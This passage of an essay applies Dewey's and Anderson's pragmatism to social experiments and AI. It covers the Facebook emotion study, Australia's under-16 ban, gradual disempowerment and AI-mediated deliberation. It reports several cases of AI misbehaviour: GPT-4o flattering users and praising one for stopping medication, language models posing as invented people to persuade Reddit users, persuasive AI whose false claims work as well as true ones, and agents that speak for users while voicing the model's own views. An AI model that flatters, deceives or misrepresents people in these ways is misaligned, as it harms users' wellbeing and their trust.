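Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of what Lippmann said about voters' ignorance but denied that experts should therefore settle policy. Lippmann had not gone quite that far, since he wanted experts to advise officials rather than replace them.

Dewey compared a policy to a shoe, whose wearer knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. Experts therefore need information that only the people affected by a policy have, and they lose touch with it once they become a separate class with "private interests and private knowledge". Even a crude device like majority voting helps, because anyone who wants a majority has to talk to people first and so learns what troubles them.

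Dewey gave experts the job of discovering and publishing facts. He thought citizens did not need the skill to carry out an investigation if they could judge what its results meant for their common concerns. He wanted everyone to treat policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to".

The comparison with shoes doesn't cover harms that people can't feel. Children who breathed lead from petrol fumes felt nothing unusual, and their parents had no reason to complain until scientists measured the lead in the children's blood. A government that only waited for complaints would have missed this harm. Dewey's division of labour allows for such cases, since he wanted experts to look for them.

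### Three models of collective intelligence

Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) compares three explanations of how a democracy can use knowledge that is scattered among its citizens. One of her examples, taken from the economist Bina Agarwal, is community forestry in India and Nepal. Governments there made village groups responsible for many local forests. Men ran most of the groups and restricted firewood cutting so that the trees could recover.

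The groups lost women's knowledge and cooperation by leaving them out. Women gathered most of the firewood and fodder, so they knew a good deal about which plants grew where and how much people could take without doing damage. Agarwal reports that in some protected areas, the time needed to collect a load of firewood rose from one or two hours to four or five. Many women broke the rules because they had no other fuel for cooking.

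The oldest of the three models is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785, four years after his book on slavery. Suppose that an odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly. The probability that the majority is right is

*P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.*

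If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is 40 per cent, the majority of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. A large forest committee whose members share a mistaken belief about firewood is therefore more likely to be wrong than a small one. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently. Discussion makes them less independent, but it is also how the men could have learned what the women knew.

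The second model comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who proved in 2004 that under certain conditions a varied group solves problems better than a group of the best individual solvers. The best individuals tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places. The conditions are that the problem must be too hard for any one person to solve every time, every member must have some competence, and someone must be able to see an improvement whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution. The group must also be fairly large and come from a large pool.

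This fits the forest case better because it explains why people with different experience are worth including. But the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem adds very little to its assumptions. The theorem also requires everyone to rank solutions in the same order. A man who wants timber to sell in ten years and a woman who needs fuel tonight may rank them differently, even if they agree about how trees grow.

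Anderson prefers Dewey's model, in which citizens with different experience discuss a problem, vote on a policy, watch its effects, and use elections, petitions and protests to report that it is failing. She values dissent after a decision as well as before it, because those who lost the vote have a reason to look for the policy's faults. The women's rule-breaking in the forests was such a report, but the committees saw only misconduct, as the magistrates in Jamaica had.

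Agarwal later studied 135 forestry groups in Gujarat and Nepal. Forests improved more where women held more of the seats on the executive committee. In Nepal, all-women committees had better regrowth, although they had received smaller and more degraded forests. She also found that women participated more actively once they held between a quarter and a third of the seats. This evidence is only suggestive, because women were not randomly assigned to committees and villages that accept women as leaders may differ in other ways.

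Many theorists reject this kind of argument for democracy. In *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, Festenstein counts followers of Hannah Arendt and Rawls among those who want to keep truth and politics apart. Others think democracy is valuable because it gives people an equal say. The forest case partly supports them, since the women had to live under the rules and so deserved a say in them even if they had known nothing useful about trees. Anderson's model explains what else a village loses by denying women a say.

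### Local trials with shared results

A national assembly cannot use local knowledge the way a village forest group can. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, the American legal scholars Dorf and Sabel (1998) describe a form of government meant to keep such knowledge in use on a national scale. In democratic experimentalism, the people a policy affects help design trials, judge the results and revise the policy.

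1. A national body states a broad objective, such as safer streets.
2. Local bodies set their own more specific goals and choose how to pursue them.
3. In return for this freedom, they report what they did and what happened.
4. The national body compares the reports and turns the best results into a standard that everyone has to meet.
5. Local bodies try to do better than the standard, and the national body revises it.

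In *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, Sabel and Simon contrast this with an approach that relies on market-like devices and gives local officials as little discretion as possible. An official who only applies a formula has fewer chances to learn that the formula is wrong.

Dorf and Sabel discuss policing in Chicago, where residents and officers in each small police district began meeting monthly in the 1990s to choose problems to work on and review progress. The political scientist Wesley Skogan found that turnout was highest in some of the poor Black neighbourhoods with the most crime, but that the city's Latino residents were underrepresented. The public has a smaller role in another of Dorf and Sabel's examples, nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and spreads the lessons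 among them. It keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot see how it compares with others.

Dorf and Sabel also argue that experiments on how to protect a right gradually change people's understanding of the right, much as Dewey thought that people's ends change when they find out what the means involve. This idea is attractive when local bodies act in good faith. But for nearly a century after the Civil War, southern states used their freedom to interpret equal rights in ways that harmed Black residents. Local freedom needs a central authority that is willing to reject some of the results and has a way of hearing from people whom local officials would rather ignore.

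### Experiments by Facebook and OpenAI

In many large trials today, the people affected have no part in the design. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw, without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with two academic researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. Facebook's software hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of posts containing negative words from others. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

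When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own writing fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer put the effect at about one emotional word in every thousand. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through a network without people meeting. But counting words is a rough way to measure emotion, since "not happy" contains a positive word.

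Kramer said the company had worried that friends' negativity might drive people away from Facebook, and wanted to check the common belief that friends' good news makes people feel left out. Users might well have wanted to know whether that belief was true, but nobody asked them. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this.

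On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

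The new version flattered people. OpenAI admitted that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One user reported that the model had praised him for giving up his medication. Complaints spread quickly, and on 28 April the company began to restore the earlier version. It later said that it had no specific test for flattery before release, and that the new ratings had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

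The thumbs-up ratings accurately showed that people liked the answers, but not whether they would approve of them after seeing what followed. Dewey called the first prizing and the second appraising. In experiments published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers more highly and trusted them more, even though those answers made them less willing to make up after a quarrel. The expert testers had come closer to appraising the model, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers.

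### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write more than 1,700 comments there under invented identities. These included a male rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

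In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the models' comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Tailoring a comment to its reader made little difference. About 18 per cent of tailored comments succeeded, compared with 17 per cent of general ones.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025. Many were furious, because the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments and members had been replying to what they thought were other people's painful memories. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers said that they could not have studied how people respond to undisclosed AI persuasion if they had disclosed it, and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. After the protest,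 they decided not to publish.

The Zurich team's defence has some force, because dishonest campaigners won't announce themselves either. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question by having models answer old forum posts and asking volunteers to rate the answers. That method gives less realistic results, but it doesn't deceive people who came for an honest argument. The Zurich team also didn't need to invent a rape victim to find out whether tailoring arguments works.

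### Australia's social media minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It doesn't penalise children or parents. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the law to Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife urged him to act. Bereaved parents also supported it, including Wayne Holdsworth, who campaigned after his son Mac was blackmailed by a criminal posing as a teenager online and took his own life. So the demand came partly from families harmed by the old arrangement. But a Senate committee gave the public only one day to comment on the bill.

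The government's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a two-year evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, whose founding director, Jeffrey Hancock, also worked on the Facebook study. The evaluation surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the law took effect and about 1,000 of them again in March and April 2026. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. But Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban* reports that many children without accounts still used social media, and that overall use dropped by only 4.4 percentage points, to 81.5 per cent.

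Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most noticed little change in their wellbeing. But the share of children who agreed that most children their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent. This matters to parents who supported the law to change what children expect of one another. One unwelcome result was that the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

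In a separate study, researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and reported in the *BMJ* that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. They found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect. Louise Holly, a health policy researcher in Geneva, said in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that it was unrealistic to expect habits to change so soon.

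These results provide little evidence about whether children are better off without social media, because so few of them stopped using it. Supporters can say that the platforms failed to carry out the policy, and critics can say that a policy nobody can carry out is a bad one. Both may be right, but supporters could go on blaming the platforms indefinitely, as Jamaican planters went on blaming idle workers. One safeguard against this is to decide beforehand what to measure. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* says that the agency has publicly registered how it will apply its chosen outcomes, which include mental health, online harms and family relationships.

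Politicians have already revised the policy. Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* reports that Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026. In *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, the Korean journalists 정 and 신 describe a further bill, passed by the lower house in October, that would make platforms protect children from features such as endless scrolling. The bill is the sort of change Dewey hoped for, since it would regulate the design of the product as well as the age of its users. Stricter age checks could cause other problems, such as making more people hand over identity documents.

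### Who controlled each trial

The table compares who controlled the main decisions in each of these trials.

| | Facebook, 2012 | OpenAI, 2025 | Zurich, 2024–25 | Australia, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set the hypothesis** | Company and academic researchers | Company | University researchers | Politicians, with pressure from parents |
| **Chose the measure** | Researchers: emotional words | Company: test scores and user ratings | Researchers: deltas | eSafety and academics, with a youth council's help |
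| **Saw the results** | Company, then the public two years later | Company, then the public through its own account | Researchers, then the public through a draft | Public, in a series of reports |
| **Could refuse** | No one knowingly, since users did not know | Users, by leaving ChatGPT | No one knowingly, since users did not know | Children, in practice, by evading the rules |
| **Could stop or reverse it** | Company | Company | Researchers, university and Reddit | Parliament and the courts |

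Australia does best on most of these questions. It is the only one of the four where outsiders could examine the policy before it began and can follow the results as they come in. Members of a youth council help eSafety shape the research and interpret the findings. But in the first two surveys, eSafety asked parents, not children, whether they supported the law. About two-thirds of parents supported it, both before and after it took effect. eSafety plans to ask children in later surveys.

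Whoever chooses the measure can decide whether a trial looks like a success. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days of the ban taking effect. A government that published only this number could have called the ban a success, but the public also saw the surveys of families, whose results were much less favorable.

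A right to leave gives people less control than it seems to. A Facebook user who disliked the company's methods could close her account, but she would lose touch with her friends, and their accounts would carry on as before. Users have more influence when they complain together. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a new model, and so many people objected that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, the quality that had gone too far in April. Their protest showed that they had lost something they valued, but not whether the model was good for them. It also worked because OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers, and people without that leverage have less influence.

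Australian children can't vote or take their business elsewhere. Noah Jones, who was 15 when the law began, is a witness in a High Court challenge to the law on the grounds that it violates the right to political communication. The court held its first hearing on the merits in November 2026. The government must review the law within two years of its start. By then, everyone who was 14 or 15 when it began will have turned 16, so the people with the most experience of losing an account will no longer benefit from changing the law.

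### What trials from above do well

Technocratic trials can answer some questions much better than public argument can. Facebook assigned users to groups at random, so only the altered feeds could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. Historians comparing sugar output in Antigua and Jamaica after emancipation had no random assignment to rely on. No Facebook user could have noticed a change of one word in a thousand. A harm that small could still matter if it affected a billion people, but only someone with access to very large numbers of people could detect it.

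These trials can also be fast. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering model after three days, whereas national Prohibition lasted almost fourteen years. Speed helps when a policy is hurting people, but only if those in charge are measuring the right thing or listening to complaints.

People may also object too readily to experiments. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) described pairs of policies to 5,873 people in sixteen studies. Many participants who would have accepted either policy for everyone disapproved of randomly assigning people to one or the other to find out which was better. But an institution that imposes an untested policy on everyone also takes a risk, and learns less from it. This is a fair defence of Facebook's use of random assignment, since the company changes its feeds constantly anyway, but it doesn't excuse the secrecy. However, punishing companies for disclosing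 experiments may encourage them to avoid the next scandal by publishing nothing.

Local democracy has its own failures. The forestry committees were local, and so were the officials who defended segregated schools. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Speakers were more likely than other local voters to be older, male and homeowners. About 63 per cent of them opposed the new housing under discussion, and 15 per cent supported it. Most of the people who might have lived in the new homes lived elsewhere. A distant agency's survey of a random sample may represent a town better than an open meeting held there.

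In the late 1990s, Mexico's government began paying poor mothers whose children attended school and health clinics. It could not reach every village at once, so officials randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait. More children, especially girls, stayed on in secondary school in the early villages. This evidence helped the programme survive a change of governing party in 2000. Officials had set the hypothesis and the measures, and the waiting families had no say, but a lottery was at least as fair a way to ration the money as letting politicians decide who got it. In 2019 an elected president ended the programme despite the evidence, so the decision still rested with voters and their representatives.

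Random assignment does not require secrecy or rule by experts. In January 2026 researchers in the English city of Bradford announced a trial in which an app would limit social media use for some pupils aged 12 to 15 while others carried on as usual. Young people helped to design it, and pupils can decline to take part. Because the trial has a comparison group, researchers should learn more from it than from the Australian surveys about how spending less time on social media affects teenagers. The British government announced its own plans to restrict social media for under-16s without waiting for the results.

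## What happens to moral learning if humans are no longer decisive

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in 2025 to keep the customers who missed it. Institutions often listen to people because they need them, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that artificial intelligence could remove that need. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. Firms needed workers, whose wages also made them customers, and states needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if nobody plans a takeover and every system does what its owner asks.

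People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these methods matter less than institutions' dependence on people. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need of their citizens' taxes or consent. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might become similar. One institution would not necessarily make up for the failure of another. If the state supported everyone whom AI had put out of work, for example, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

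This had not happened when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. Pay for human labour had made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and algorithms had taken over only a small share of economic choices, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation. But the labour share doesn't measure who makes the decisions. A bank could keep paying all its loan officers while they approved whatever the software suggested. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

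Slavery is an obvious problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because plantations depended completely on their workers and treated them atrociously. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that existing institutions are just. Anderson's theory also explains the case, since an owner's need for labour protects workers only if they can withhold it, and enslaved people could do so only at terrible risk. AI might instead leave people free to refuse but make their refusal unimportant.

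### A strike when the employer can replace the strikers

Suppose two hundred people at an insurance company decide claims for sick pay. The company makes each of them close forty cases a day. They know that at this speed they are turning down people who are entitled to the money. Managers dismiss their complaints, and the workers go on strike.

The assessors help the company learn morally, whether or not it wants them to. They notice the harm first because they read the doctors' letters. When they strike, unpaid claims pile up within a week and customers start to leave, so the quota costs the company business. When the managers finally negotiate, they blame slow staff for the mistakes, and the assessors help interpret the results by showing them which files went wrong and why. The company cuts the quota to twenty-five, and the assessors can strike again if someone quietly raises it next year,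 so they also help reverse a bad norm and keep it reversed.

Now suppose the company has an AI system that can decide the same claims. The strike costs the company very little, and the managers don't need to find out what would bring the strikers back. They can judge the new arrangement by a measure of their own, such as the number of claims closed. After a year the assessors have found other work, so if the company regretted the change, it would have to train new staff. The system might spot wrongly refused claims better than the assessors did, but only if the company asked it to look for them.

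Part of this argument comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who say that unions would lose leverage once employers had AI alternatives, and that firms and workers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace. They write about power and resources, so the consequences for moral knowledge are an inference. If Anderson is right that people with power examine a norm seriously only when they can no longer enforce it easily, the managers will lose their main reason to examine the quota. The loss of the assessors' skills also matters if Dewey is right that a policy is a hypothesis, because without those skills the hypothesis is harder to give up.

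People whose claims the company refuses can still go to court or to a newspaper, but each knows about only one refusal, whereas the assessors had seen thousands.

Employers replaced strikers long before AI. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept many flights going. The government then hired new controllers, who did the same stressful job and formed their own union in 1987. Nobody can count on software that replaces strikers to come to share their grievance, as human replacements can.

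Workers may also use their leverage to protect it. In 2023, while studios still needed their work, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that prevents studios from making them use AI or treating its output as a writer's work.

### When humans are consulted but cannot decide

In the mildest form of disempowerment, institutions still ask people what they think but no longer have to act on the answers. AI could make this consultation much better. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, whose rules of discussion are similar to Kitcher's.

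1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
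5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the others liked best. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after only reading one another's opinions. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

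The machine's lead of 56 to 44 over amateur mediators is modest, and its statements were also longer. The preference for revised statements is more interesting to a pragmatist, because it suggests that the system made good use of complaints. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a discussion of the study by several of the same researchers, reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minority opinions more than their share.

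But the groups spent about fifteen minutes on each question, and nobody had to live with the result. In Dewey's terms, they produced a hypothesis they all liked but did not test it. Agreement on wording can also hide the complaint that mattered. Planters and freed people in Jamaica might both have signed a statement in favour of fair wages for regular work while disagreeing completely about who should own the land. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people are supposed to speak and think for themselves.

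Somebody also has to choose how the system counts opinions. An earlier version of the machine tried several rules, from weighing everyone equally to considering only the person who disagreed most. Its designers see this choice as an advantage because anyone can inspect the rule, but it also gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the rule. Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when told that AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical about AI.

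Consultation can work even when the people consulted have little to withhold. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper opens with the American rules for allocating kidneys, which critics in the early 2000s thought unfair to some groups, including older patients. Patients, doctors and experts discussed the rules over many rounds, and officials eventually adopted a formula that weighs ten factors. Kidney patients could not realistically go on strike, so the case counts against the claim that only disruption gets people heard. The process took twenty years, and a good AI mediator might have made it much shorter. But the officials still answered to elected politicians and relied on human doctors.

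Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections and public hearings could continue after rulers have stopped depending on citizens. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was, and citizens would find the reasoning too complicated to dispute. People would still be heard but would no longer be decisive. Rulers might still learn which policies hurt, and well-meaning ones would respond. But Anderson's theory gives a reason to expect rulers to listen less well, because they could explain complaints away without consequence.

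### When AI systems speak for people

Most people don't have time to take part in hundreds of public discussions, but an AI representative could do it for them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website to try this out. An AI agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It then joins discussions on its own initiative, writes an opinion in the user's name, proposes joint statements and ranks those of other agents. The user can correct any of this at any time, and a weekly email points out the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

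At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649), though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues think the agents may have been filling gaps with the underlying model's own view of the topic.

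Users seldom noticed or objected. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but silence is poor evidence of consent when people don't know what their agent has said in their name. Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it does in future. Users have to find and change its earlier opinions themselves, and this work grows with the number of opinions the agent has submitted.

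A better agent might fix much of this. Dewey's account of value judgments raises a harder problem, because it holds that people find out what they value partly by living with the results. The mathematics teacher did not know that she wanted pupils to ask about their mistakes until they did. An agent that had interviewed her beforehand would have reported, accurately, that she wanted the class to work hard. To keep up with her, it would have to ask her again, and she could learn from a discussion only if she took part in it or at least read it. Low and colleagues also recognise this problem, observing that deliberation is supposed to change people's minds and that the agents do most of the deliberating on their site.

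Condorcet also spoke for people he had not asked. Habermolt's users are much better off than those people, since they choose their agents and can dismiss them. But an official who wanted to avoid angry citizens might find it easier to deal with their agents. An agent can report that its user objects to a policy, but it can't refuse to go to work, and its objection causes nobody any trouble unless the user gives it the power to act for her.

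### When AI systems take part on their own account

AI systems already take part in public argument, and they are good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Ordinary people shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points more than a chat about something neutral did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, after about eight hours of paid preparation on topics they had chosen. The AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

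Debaters who then practised against the AI did not improve by a statistically significant amount. They were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits, and about 12 with them. Speakers who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell which partners had told them falsehoods. In another of the experiments, an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised their donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

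Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to nearly nothing. In the experiment on giving, there was no detectable difference after four and a half months. People who volunteer for online studies also pay more attention than most voters would. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to replace someone's moral outlook, but many people talk to chatbots every day.

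For moral learning, the finding about false claims is more worrying than the size of the effect. Argument helps people correct a norm if the side with better reasons tends to win. If the side that produces the most claims tends to win instead, a campaign with more computing power can defeat people who know from experience how a norm affects them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies building these systems could influence a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

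In these experiments, the researchers told the models what to argue for. A model can also influence people without anyone intending it, by repeating their opinions back to them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this could entrench false or harmful beliefs. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI adviser all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person takes her own measurements and consults the AI, which learns only from what people tell it. She treats its answer as independent evidence, although it already reflects her opinion. She therefore counts her opinion twice, becomes more confident, and reports that confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

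Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, *λ₁* the weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief, and *λ₂* the weight each person gives to the AI's answer. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group settles on a false belief if

*(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.*

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies the influence of old opinions each time they travel from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 4. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything people discover later. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the group finds the right answer.

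Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet in a large population than it looks. People also check facts, and AI systems can learn from sources other than their users. The model is most useful for showing that a group can go wrong even if all its members are honest and make good measurements. It assumes that there is a correct answer, which some pragmatists would not grant for every moral question.

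Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate a hundred people, whose opinions on subjects such as population decline came from the same Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers used. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised what they believed. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, they had no new experiences that could contradict the authority, unlike the employee in the firm with the night messages, whose sleepless nights were evidence that no summary of her colleagues' opinions contained.

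Their evidence about real people is mixed. The researchers measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on one website over a year. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to the older GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three changes of model version. An analysis that followed the heaviest users found the same direction of change on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant.

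Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type is also an uncertain guide to what they believe, since a student who asks only about her essay may have as many opinions as before. The study gives a reason to watch for lock-in but does not show that it is happening. If it did happen, people could keep their votes and their right to protest and still learn less, because fewer would have unusual complaints.

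A chatbot that repeats opinions or argues when told to is not taking part in moral learning in its own right. To do so, it would have to make claims of its own, or other participants would have to need its acceptance before they could change a norm. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems that control property, and a culture that passes mainly between machines. If norms could harm such systems, Misak's argument would seem to apply to them, since an inquirer may not rule out a witness in advance for being the wrong kind of thing. Whether they could be harmed is a separate question, and their complaints would be hard to interpret. A company can train a system to complain constantly or never, so its protest would be weaker evidence of harm than a slave's escape was.

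A right to be heard would also not settle whether AI systems should vote. Their owners can copy them, and if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win. Anderson's theory suggests a further danger if AI systems became decisive and people no longer were. Norms would still be corrected, but in response to what troubled the AI systems, because people could be ignored.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

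*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Progress could stall, or employers could find that they still want people for many jobs. But the argument for gradual disempowerment only requires AI to become good and cheap enough to do most of the work that now gives people leverage, even if progress stops after that.

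AI could also strengthen people's position by making it easier to complain. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain her lease and draft a letter, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer rivals. More people could then report harm, and sooner. But a complaint that takes no effort is weaker evidence of harm. When the American communications regulator asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million submitted by one college student. That happened before modern chatbots, which can make every fake letter different. If officials cannot tell real complaints from fake ones, they have an excuse to ignore them all.

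A stronger objection is that rights and votes give people leverage whether or not anyone needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most rich countries hesitate to cut pensions. Norway has earned large sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, which suggests that rentier states are unresponsive mainly where oil wealth came before strong democratic institutions. If so, countries that already have such institutions might keep them through a transition to AI.

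Kulveit and colleagues can answer that votes matter because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result and can refuse an order to ignore it. If AI systems did their jobs, a government that controlled the systems would not have to fear a refusal. The history of the American South supports this answer. Black men kept a constitutional right to vote after Reconstruction, but they could no longer use it once the federal government stopped protecting them. Landowners needed their labour throughout, so economic need did not protect their votes either. Rights seem to survive when someone with power is willing to enforce them, and AI might change who enforces them.

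People have used their control of norms to keep women from taking degrees at Cambridge and Black voters from the polls in Louisiana, so one might ask whether that control deserves so much protection. An AI administrator with no financial stake in slavery might have judged emancipation more fairly than the planters did. This is a good argument against giving the last word to whichever people happen to be powerful, but a much weaker one for disempowering everyone, since the freed people would lose their say along with the planters. The administrator would also need someone to correct the mistakes it had acquired in training, and the people living under its rules would be the first to feel them.

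Suppose whatever decided moral questions in place of humans made no mistakes and gave everyone better norms than they would have chosen. Anderson and Dewey could admit that life had improved. But people who had taken no part in working out the norms might not know what problems the norms solved, and would find it hard to repair them when circumstances changed.

### Pragmatist proposals for AI

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption, common in thinking about AI safety, that people would agree on one morality if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. On that assumption, an AI system could aim at whatever people would agree on. They think some disagreements never go away, however much people learn, and that societies hold together through courts,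 legislatures and habits of compromise. The title comes from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than to seeing something true more clearly.

Leibo and colleagues therefore want designers to ask how people can live together, instead of which values an AI system should have. They think a system should fit its conduct to its setting, let communities adapt it, keep adjusting as norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities. This would make lock-in less likely, since a false belief that took hold in one community would be less likely to spread to all of them. Their approach also resembles Kitcher's view that progress has no fixed destination. But Kitcher still has a standard for judging one community's norms worse than another's, and Misak thinks moral beliefs aim at truth. Leibo and colleagues give up more than either, because they treat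 even the standards for establishing facts as products of particular cultures.

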